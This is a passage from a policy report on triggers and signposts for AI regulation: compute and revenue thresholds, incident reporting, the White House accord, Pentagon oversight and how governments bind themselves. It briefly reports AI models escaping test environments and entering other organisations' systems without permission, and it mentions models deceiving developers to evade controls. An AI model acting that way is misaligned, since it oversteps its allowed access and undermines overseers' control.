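California's SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework like those AI companies had already begun to write voluntarily. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Paypers, a payments industry news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

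| Measure | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| US order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 training operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
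| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework (larger developers) and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
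| Illinois's SB 315 | A large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models before earning much revenue, and would avoid the heavier duties.

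California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which developers the law covers, though the legislature does not have to follow the recommendation.

### Triggers that wait for harm

The state laws and the AI Act also require developers to report serious incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that the definitions in California's law and the AI Act will miss many of the incidents that matter.

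Gomez and colleagues' first complaint is that most of these triggers apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer would probably know about the theft but not about what the thief did next. Gomez and colleagues find only one trigger in California's law that doesn't require confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. International health rules are stricter, and require a country to report even a single case of smallpox at once.

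*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four recent cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models also got beyond their test environments. California's law would probably not require a developer to report incidents like these if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived anyone.

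Thresholds can also be too high or too vague. California counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These numbers are clear, but a cyberattack that caused 10,000 people documented psychological harm would fall below both. The AI Act refers to "serious harm" to health without giving developers a way to measure seriousness. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for digital incidents in finance, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

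They propose a sequence of eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
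5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is the harm?
6. Would containing it take international coordination?
7. Would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed. A yes to the fourth means officials assess the related incidents together, so many small harms can set off a trigger that none would set off alone.

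Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries and three warranted no international response. A Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool was an easy case. Harder cases included thousands of users creating sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would count as a severe incident, but the team counted the images together as one. Even together, they did not reach the required level in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result depended partly on judgement. The same team designed the questions and scored the incidents, and ten cases are too few to estimate how often the method would produce false alarms or misses.

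Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that activates whenever this harm exists would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an unusual increase instead, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires a reliable record of the normal level, but developers hold most of the data and have the least reason to report it.

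Under this scheme, "escalate" means only that countries need to coordinate, so even a perfect reporting trigger would start discussions between governments without obliging them to change policy.

### A European condition that became a date

The EU nearly made the start date of part of the AI Act depend on a condition instead of fixing it in advance. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies would normally show that they comply by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies were behind schedule.

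In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules until it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. The duties would have started six months after that decision, or 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, when the duties would begin even if the standards were still missing.

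The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the condition and made the two final dates the actual starting dates. Their main reason was legal certainty. A company can plan staff and budgets around a known date more easily than around an announcement that might come any time in the next two years.

The Commission's condition was sensible in principle, because companies would struggle to meet rules that nobody had explained in detail. But the Commission would have decided for itself whether the condition had been met, while companies pressed it for more time. A national AI strategy would share this weakness. Many of those companies also help to write the standards, so they could have delayed the rules by working slowly. The fixed dates remove these problems but are less flexible. If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, lawmakers will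 have to choose between enforcing unclear rules and passing another delay.

The final dates were a useful part of the original design, and planners could add similar dates to other triggers. For example, a government that tied a review of its chip policy to a test result could also set a date for holding the review if the result never came.

### The White House accord and the proposals to slow down

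On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to four layers of oversight for their most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Under the first layer, companies are to monitor areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

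Neither this account nor Mascellino's mentions any condition under which the government would have to act. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but "eventually" is too vague to serve as a trigger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. If a company's auditor finds a serious failure next year, these two views could lead to opposite conclusions about whether a law is due.

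The executive order that Trump signed the same day changes vocabulary more than policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term applies to everything American law already defines as AI. The president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In the meantime, the change makes it harder to write signposts that refer to superintelligence. Strategists such as Sullivan and Feldman use the word for AI that far outpaces humans, but official American usage now also covers an ordinary spam filter, so a rule that takes effect "when superintelligence arrives" would already be triggered under that usage.

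The administration's more practical order of June 2026 asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, reports that the order also provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. A month should be enough for testing, since METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, but it leaves little time to prepare for the results. Early access gives officials a signpost, but to turn it into a trigger they would also have to decide which result leads to which action.

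Some AI company employees want the government to go further. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 of them asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing these tools would mainly be a hedging action. If governments could slow development and verify that others had slowed too, they could respond faster once they decided to, and could set a later trigger.

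Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November, would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The waiting period is a trigger, though somebody would have to define "much stronger". It would also be fairly mild, because even a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling of time horizons if they double every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The power to block training doesn't commit the government to act, because officials could have good evidence of danger and still decide not to use it.

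Axios reported in December that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so the company has much to gain from rules that its competitors find hard to meet. Mandatory audits and evaluators cost a large company proportionally less than a small one. But the waiting period would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having a public body set the thresholds. Rejecting the whole plan because of who proposed it would leave the same companies to choose the safeguards.

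### What governments have obliged themselves to do

In December 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon a formal duty to think about much more powerful AI. Section 1535 of the annual defence act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose members include the deputy secretary of defence and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which reproduces the text, the committee must:

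- analyse where AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI)
- assess what rivals might do with it
- propose a strategy for the department, with measurable goals for its spending

The committee has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report will be public. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

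These are the parts of a signpost system, but the law doesn't connect them to a trigger. No finding about AI or about China would oblige the Pentagon to change anything. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. That definition might have served as a starting point, but Congress removed it, and the final text uses the term without defining it.

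The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found that as of 30 June no public material showed whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. They do not think this proves a failure, because the law does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public about either step. Senator Jim Banks had written to the defence secretary in March to ask for a briefing within 60 days.

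Basumallik and colleagues see other reasons to doubt that the committee will achieve much. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have demanding jobs and may send deputies. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and AI will have advanced a lot by then. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow almost sevenfold in the ten months between the deadlines for creating the committee and delivering its report.

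Related Pentagon offices have also had problems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department's chief AI office, whose head sits on the committee, was renamed on Trump's orders. Vincent (2026) writes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to share the kind of information it used to give the public.

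Several other rules put duties on governments. The table groups them by what starts the duty.

| What starts the duty | Rule | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Section 1535 of the defence act | Report on the future of AI by 31 January 2027 |
| A date | California's SB 53 | Recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027 |
| A date | US security memorandum of June 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, then review it every year |
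| A date | US order of September 2026 | Draft a new legal definition within 60 days |
| The government's own decision | Section 1061 of the defence act | Tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the rules on autonomous weapons, and explain why |
| A change in technology | EU AI Act | Amend the compute threshold when necessary |

A presidential memorandum, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, requires a review of the weapons directive. The rule on waivers is the most interesting American example because it requires officials to report an override. The Pentagon may waive its normal review of an autonomous weapon when the military need is urgent, but it must give its reasons in writing. Governments could copy this rule for chip exports by requiring a written explanation whenever they ignore a signpost.

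Governments often use dates as triggers because nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and a deadline can produce results. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) gave officials 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan that July. But a fixed date stays the same whether AI progress stalls or doubles in speed.

Congress can also attach a penalty when it wants the Pentagon to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists one in the same defence act. Section 1509 limits spending on a military command network until the defence secretary produces a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Section 1535 has no such penalty, so the department would face little more than a difficult hearing if its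 report were late or empty.

A proposed amendment to the next American defence act would go further towards a national system of signposts. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which the North Carolina congressman offered in June, would have the Pentagon define several tiers of AGI to inform intelligence collection, procurement and national strategy. The tiers would emphasise abilities such as cyberattack, strategic deception and research that produces more powerful AI. A dedicated team would track China's progress and assess at least once a year how well American technology controls were holding it back. The Pentagon would also run exercises and write plans for responding to a crisis.

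The amendment would therefore supply an owner, a set of tiers and some prepared plans, but reaching a higher tier would not start any of the plans. It also provides that nothing in it limits the defence secretary's existing authority. If the team found that chip controls had stopped working, it would recommend changes, but the officials who received the recommendation could leave the controls as they were.

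## Can a government legally and politically bind itself?

A government can promise today to halt chip sales when its lead in AI falls to nine months, but it or its successor will still decide whether to keep that promise. A legislature can pass a rule that takes effect when officials find that a specified condition has been met, but a later legislature can usually repeal it. A government can still make abandoning the promise slower, more public or more expensive.

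### Why promises go stale

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives patents as an example. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. A government that always did what was best at the time would refuse the patent, and inventors who expected this would invent less.

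Diffusion has the same problem. A government that wants other countries to build on its AI should promise them a steady supply of chips. Once those countries depend on the chips, the government may gain by keeping chips at home during a shortage, or by threatening to cut off supply in trade talks. Customers who foresee this will buy less.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, houses on a flood plain, is closer to denial. A government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces it will not build dams. But people know it will protect them if enough of them move in, so they build houses and the government builds the dams.

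Chip companies could behave like those householders. Suppose that halting sales to a rival would bring a country $6 billion in security benefits. The halt would cost $2 billion if its chip companies had done little business with the rival, and $10 billion if they had built factories to serve it. The government announces that it will halt sales at a nine-month lead. If the companies believe this, they don't build the factories, and the halt brings a net gain of $4 billion. If they build them anyway, the halt would bring a net loss of $4 billion, so a government free to choose would let sales continue. The companies can work this out in advance, so they build. They would not build if the government were bound by a rule it could not escape.

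Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should choose good rules and keep to them. They prefer simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggest making rules hard to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying new monetary or fiscal rules for two years before they take effect.

Their argument applies only when people act on what they expect the government to do. The sea, for example, rises at the same rate whether or not London plans a new barrier. A government may still want a binding rule in such cases because its leaders might otherwise put off an expensive decision for too long.

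### Who is tying up whom?

The usual image of self-binding is Homer's Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in a 1979 book on precommitment, but later came to doubt that it describes constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors only want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. In an essay on the same change of mind, he warns that treating a society as one large person can be very misleading.

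A cabinet that writes its chip controls into law may therefore be more worried about the party that could win the next election than about its own weakness. That party may have an equally sincere view of what the country needs.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who begs to be released. The crew at least know what the Sirens do to sailors. Officials have no comparable knowledge when a president in 2028 wants to ignore a trigger written in 2026. The president may be giving in to exporters, or may know something that the trigger's drafters did not.

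Governments do sometimes bind themselves in the stricter sense. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, describe how members of Congress could agree that some military bases had to close while each expected to give way to voters at home. All of them could gain by letting a commission choose which bases to close. An AI trigger would have the same appeal if most legislators favoured a halt but expected pressure from local chip companies when the time came.

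### Rules that wait for a fact

American law has long allowed Congress to pass a rule whose effect depends on a fact the president determines. The Tariff Act of 1890 let the president suspend its free-trade provisions for countries that discriminated against American products. Opponents argued that this gave the president the power to make law. According to Levy's *Field v. Clark 143 U.S. 649 (1892)*, the Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had set adequate standards for the president to follow. Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* compares the arrangement to a speed limit, which the legislature sets and the police check whether a driver has broken.

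In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a 1922 law that directed the president to raise or lower tariffs to match the difference between production costs at home and abroad. This law was more like an AI trigger, because the cost difference could change repeatedly. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* reports that, apart from a brief period in the 1930s, the Court has consistently upheld such grants of authority.

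Congress could therefore provide that licences to sell advanced chips lapse when the president finds that the American lead has fallen to nine months. A president who wanted sales to continue might never make the finding, so the law would also need a deadline and, preferably, someone other than the president to measure the lead.

Congress has to be careful about whom it chooses to carry out a precommitment. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down part of the Gramm-Rudman law, which ordered spending cuts when the deficit passed a cap. The law let an official whom Congress could remove determine the cuts, and the Court held that such an official could not exercise executive power.

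### Can a statute protect itself from repeal?

Under these cases, Congress can bind the president but not the next Congress. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that an Ohio legislature could move a county seat even though an earlier law had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat.

Posner and Vermeule think American law should drop the rule against entrenchment, which bars a legislature from protecting a statute against repeal by a later simple majority. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and says that only a two-thirds majority can repeal the ban. A later simple majority could get round this by first repealing the two-thirds requirement, unless the statute applies that requirement to itself as well.

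The main benefit of entrenching a policy is that other people can rely on it. A government might borrow more cheaply if a simple majority could not cancel the debt. It could also entrench a large military budget to show an adversary that it was serious about defence, instead of stationing troops abroad where withdrawing them would be politically damaging.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that every legislature already binds its successors. Suppose a legislature keeps bicycles out of a park by replacing its concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cyclists back has to pay for new concrete, yet nobody calls the gravel unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to treat a voting rule differently, since it also makes change harder.

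The analogy leaves out a difference that matters to voters. A majority can always replace the gravel if it is willing to pay, but a two-thirds rule can defeat a majority no matter how much it is willing to spend.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) reply in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that the original meaning of the Constitution prohibits entrenchment, and that allowing it would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. They also object that a bare majority could protect its own preferences from everyone who came later. They generally accept entrenchment as good policy only if a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal, because the higher threshold for passage should improve the law. By that standard, a simple majority should be able to repeal a chip trigger that passed by 51 votes to 49.

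Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that Posner and Vermeule's proposal is incoherent unless it says whether courts should enforce an entrenched law, a question on which they take no position. Posner and Vermeule maintain that a law can be binding even if no court enforces it. That may be right as legal theory, but a chip company deciding whether to build a factory needs to know what will happen in practice.

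The US Senate shows how fragile an unenforced rule can be. Its rules require 60 votes to end debate on most business and bar a simple majority from changing that requirement. Posner and Vermeule wrote in 2002 that successive Senates had obeyed these rules, but in 2013 and 2017 simple majorities reinterpreted them so that 51 votes could end debate on nominations.

Even a rule that nobody can repeal may be easy to evade. In the park example, a later legislature could define bicycles as vehicles made before 1900, or order the police to concentrate on litter. A government that no longer wanted a chip trigger could redefine "advanced chip" or stop funding the inspectors. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts already deal with evasion of ordinary laws, but this depends on courts being willing to intervene.

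### Britain and Germany

The British doctrine is that no Parliament can bind its successor. The jurist A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that Parliament could change any law. Parliament limited its own terms to three years in 1694, and in 1716 its members voted to lengthen them. Posner and Vermeule point out that some British laws meant to be permanent did last a long time, including the laws uniting England with Scotland and Britain with Ireland. These laws survived more because of politics than because of any legal bar on repeal. A British government with a secure majority could therefore repeal an AI trigger soon after it became inconvenient.

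Germany can bind itself more firmly by putting a policy in its constitution, which only a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament can amend. It did this in 2009 with the "debt brake", which from 2016 limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP.

In March 2025 the parliament loosened the limit. According to OSW's *Agency on credit* (2025), the amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP, allowed the states to borrow again, and set up a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had claimed during the campaign that Germany could modernise without new borrowing. He changed his position after the 23 February election, citing the shift in American policy under President Trump.

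The parties forming the new government did not expect to have enough votes in the new parliament, so they put the change to the old one before its term ended. On 18 March, 512 of its 733 members voted in favour, 23 more than necessary. The upper house agreed three days later. Courts had refused to stop the old parliament from voting, according to Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*.

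The two-thirds rule did not prevent the override, but it gave the Green party, whose votes were needed, a strong bargaining position. DW (2025) reports that the Greens won a promise of €100 billion in climate investment. Breaking his word also hurt Merz politically. In a poll that OSW cites, 44% of his party's supporters said they felt betrayed.

The debt brake was a real constraint, since it had held for years against governments that wanted to spend more. But it may have held too long. OSW considers the reform three years late, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had already shown the need for it. A three-year delay would be far too long for AI, because time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time if they double every 3.6 months.

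The same two-thirds rule now makes the amendment just as hard to undo. Further reform is also difficult. In July 2026 a government commission on the debt brake reportedly could not agree, and the finance minister was due to receive three separate proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).

### Weaker ways to make a promise stick

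Most governments can't or won't put an AI trigger in a constitution, but they can make an override harder in other ways. The table shows how seven of these would apply to the government that sells chips to its rival.

| Device | How it could work | What an override would take |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | Licences lapse at a nine-month lead unless the head of government signs a waiver | A leader has to take responsibility in public |
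| Fast-track vote | Legislators must vote on any waiver within 30 days | Each legislator has to take a recorded position |
| Independent measuring body | A testing institute certifies the lead | Leaders have to dispute its finding or replace its staff |
| Expiry date | Permission to sell ends every year | Supporters of sales have to win a new vote |
| Money already appropriated | Funds for extra inspectors become available at the trigger | The legislature has to take the money back |
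| Treaty | Allies agree to halt their own sales at the same reading | The government has to break its word to allies, which may then resume selling |
| Public promise | The head of government announces the trigger and the response | The leader loses credibility |

With a default action, a divided cabinet ends sales by doing nothing, so opponents of a halt can no longer win by delay.

Congress can also guard against quiet repeal. Under the National Emergencies Act, a later law supersedes the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it supersedes it. A simple majority can still repeal the Act, but not by slipping a contradictory clause into a long bill. Posner and Vermeule consider this a sensible compromise, because an open repeal attracts attention.

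Fast-track votes have two weaknesses. The Congressional Review Act created a special procedure for rejecting regulations, but either house can change its own part of that procedure at any time. The president who signed a waiver can also veto a bill that cancels it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. A better design would have waivers expire after a fixed period unless Congress passed a law to extend them, so that the trigger would apply if Congress did nothing.

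An independent body makes the measurement harder to manipulate. Posner and Vermeule see the Federal Reserve as an attempt to protect low inflation by giving monetary policy to an institution that politicians can interfere with only by doing themselves great political harm. An AI testing institute would take years to earn a similar reputation. Leaders could also underfund it unless its budget was secure for several years.

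Expiry dates are lawful and easy to write, but each one reopens the same dispute. James Madison warned in 1790 that if all laws expired at regular intervals, violent struggles would break out between those who wanted to revive the old rules and those who wanted to change them. Yearly renewal of chip sales would keep lobbyists on both sides constantly at work.

Funding is harder for a later government to reverse once contracts are signed, because cancelling them can mean paying damages. This is most useful for hedges such as cyber defences. If one government has already ordered the equipment, its successor is likely to complete the work even if it is less worried about AI.

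If a government makes its commitment in a treaty, foreign governments will also object if it backs out. The United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to join a treaty. Congress can later pass a law that conflicts with the treaty, but the United States is still bound by its obligation to the other countries. Negotiating a treaty takes a long time, so a government would have to start well before its signpost neared the trigger.

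Public promises are the quickest way for a government to bind itself, but often the weakest. Friedrich Merz broke one and still became Germany's chancellor. The value of a promise depends on whether voters and foreign governments punish leaders who back down.

### The case for staying free

The most practical objection is that a government bound by an old rule can't use what it has learned since. Posner and Vermeule accept this drawback and say governments should weigh it against the benefits in each case. A trigger loses less information than a fixed policy because the response depends on what happens, but it uses only the kinds of information its designers thought of. For example, a trigger based on METR's original tests would have become less useful once the best models' abilities exceeded what those tests could measure. Leaders therefore need a way to override a trigger when its measure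 fails, and the trigger should expire after a year or two so that someone has to update it.

Others object on behalf of voters. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow one generation to pre-empt the consent of the next. His answer, as summarised in adambrown.info's *Holmes*, is that an inherited constitution can protect democratic debate. This is a good defence of rules about elections, but a poor one for chip controls, which voters may reasonably want to change. A trigger that a simple majority can repeal doesn't need that defence. It can also make leaders more accountable than they would be if the policy simply continued, because a signed waiver shows who decided to keep selling chips.

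National security is the hardest case. A president may have secret intelligence that contradicts the public measure, or may want to offer chips to a rival for something more valuable. A fixed rule could ruin the negotiation. Yet Congress has tied foreign trade to presidential findings since the nineteenth century, and a waiver allows both secrecy and bargaining. The president could publish a short explanation and give the classified reasons to a committee. The greater danger is that waivers become routine and the trigger no longer constrains anyone.

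These objections rule out an automatic trigger for a halt to chip sales. The halt would take effect even if the measurement behind it were faulty, and legislators could still repeal the trigger if they disliked the result. Automatic triggers remain suitable for cheap steps that officials can easily reverse, such as extra inspections.

A default trigger is still workable if the signpost is reliable enough that it is safe to let the trigger take effect automatically. Otherwise, a government should adopt at most a review trigger. In the chip example, licences would lapse 30 days after an independent body confirmed a nine-month lead, unless the head of government signed a waiver and gave reasons. The waiver would last 90 days, and only the legislature could extend it. If the lead kept shrinking by half a month every month, it would shrink by another month and a half during the waiver.

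## What happened when governments tied policy to automatic triggers in other fields?

Legislatures, central banks and the UN Security Council have all tied policy to triggers. Some changed policy on schedule, while politicians ignored others for years. The six cases below cover budgets, health insurance, interest rates, a pandemic, nuclear diplomacy and weapons buying. They differ most in what someone had to do to stop the triggered response.

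### Automatic cuts to the US budget

In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit too far above the limit, the president had to order a "sequester", a set of automatic, largely across-the-board spending cuts (Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, 2001). The Act's sponsors hoped this would never happen, and one said the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action" (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

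The Act gave the final say on the size of the cuts to the comptroller general, who heads the federal audit office. This kept the measurement away from the president's own budget staff, but the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress could remove the comptroller general. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office, which was less independent, and in the same law loosened the trigger by moving the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

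Sequesters did take effect for three fiscal years. Even so, the actual deficit in those years exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. One reason is that the trigger was based on the forecast deficit. An administration could meet the limit with an optimistic forecast, and no further cuts followed if the deficit turned out higher.

In 1990 Congress replaced deficit targets with caps on annual spending and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefit increases. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains that these controls were meant to preserve savings Congress had just agreed to, whereas the 1985 Act was meant to force it to find new ones. Congress extended the controls twice, and they lasted until 2002, though it avoided sequesters of $6.8 billion for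 2000 and $10.5 billion for 2001.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 returned to the threat of automatic cuts. According to Konigsberg (2019), in *The Annual Sequester of Mandatory Spending through FY2029*, caps on annual spending were projected to save $917 billion, and a bipartisan committee from both houses was to negotiate a further $1.5 trillion in savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would save $1.2 trillion. The signpost was therefore the committee's failure to agree, which required no measurement.

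The committee failed to reach a deal in November 2011. Congress postponed the automatic cuts by two months, but they began on 1 March 2013 and took about $85 billion from that year's budget. In April the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within a week, Congress voted to let the agency use money from elsewhere in its budget.

Congress then raised the caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 law put that year's combined limit $138 billion above the previous year's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2018). By contrast, Congress extended the automatic cuts to mandatory spending, such as Medicare payments, which were due to end in 2021. By 2019 it had extended them to 2029, partly because the projected savings helped to pay for other laws.

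In both decades the cuts took effect because stopping them required a new law and Congress could not agree on one in time. Congress eased the cuts once it could agree.

### The Medicare funding warning

Medicare is the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Payroll taxes and premiums cover part of the cost, and general tax revenue covers much of the rest. In 2003 Congress added a trigger to draw attention to the general-revenue share. Medicare's trustees project each year whether that share will exceed 45% in the current fiscal year or any of the next six. If they project this in two reports in a row, it triggers a funding warning. The president must then send Congress a bill within 15 days of presenting the next budget, and Congress must consider a bill under fast-track rules.

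The trustees issued a warning every year from 2007 to 2013 and have done so every year since 2018. The latest, in the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), is the ninth in a row and the 16th overall. By April 2022, the warnings had led to one presidential proposal and no law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). AARP's *Medicare Trust Fund Still Faces Shortfall in 7 Years, 2026 Report Says* (2026) reports that no president had sent a proposal in more than a decade.

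George W. Bush is the only president to have sent Congress a proposal in response to a Medicare funding warning. He sent it in February 2008, and members of both houses introduced it as a bill 11 days later. In July the House of Representatives voted to switch off its fast-track rules for such bills for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next Congress. Each vote needed only a majority in one house. Later Congresses left the rules in place but still passed no such bill, although House committees were supposed to produce one by 30 June even if the president had not sent a proposal.

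Presidents also had a legal excuse for not following the requirement. When Bush signed the 2003 law, he objected that the Constitution lets the president decide which measures to recommend. The Obama administration told a senator in 2013 that it considered the requirement advisory. The Congressional Research Service doubts the constitutional argument because the president can still choose what the bill says, but no court has had to rule on the Medicare requirement.

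The measure is precise, but Congress could satisfy it without achieving much. In an example based on estimates for 2012, Medicare cost $585.0 billion and had $289.3 billion in revenue of its own. The general-revenue share was (585.0 − 289.3)/585.0, or 50.5%. Another $32.5 billion in payroll taxes would have lowered it to 45%. But payroll taxes go to the hospital fund, while general revenue mostly supports a separate fund for doctors and drugs. The warning would have stopped without any reduction in the burden on general revenue.

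The trustees are not very independent either. Four of them are senior administration officials, and the two seats for members of the public have been empty since July 2015. They still issued warnings, but the trigger failed at the next step because a president or Congress that failed to act faced no consequences.

### Interest rates and unemployment

After the 2008 financial crisis, two central banks tied interest rates to unemployment so that businesses would not expect an early rate rise. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as US unemployment was above 6.5%, forecast inflation was no more than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations were stable.

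The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with an unemployment threshold of 7%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) lists three "knockouts" that would cancel the guidance. Two concerned inflation, and the third was a threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain. The Bank stressed that 7% was a "threshold" and not a "trigger", because reaching it would make officials reconsider interest rates without obliging them to raise them. An AI planner would call this a review trigger.

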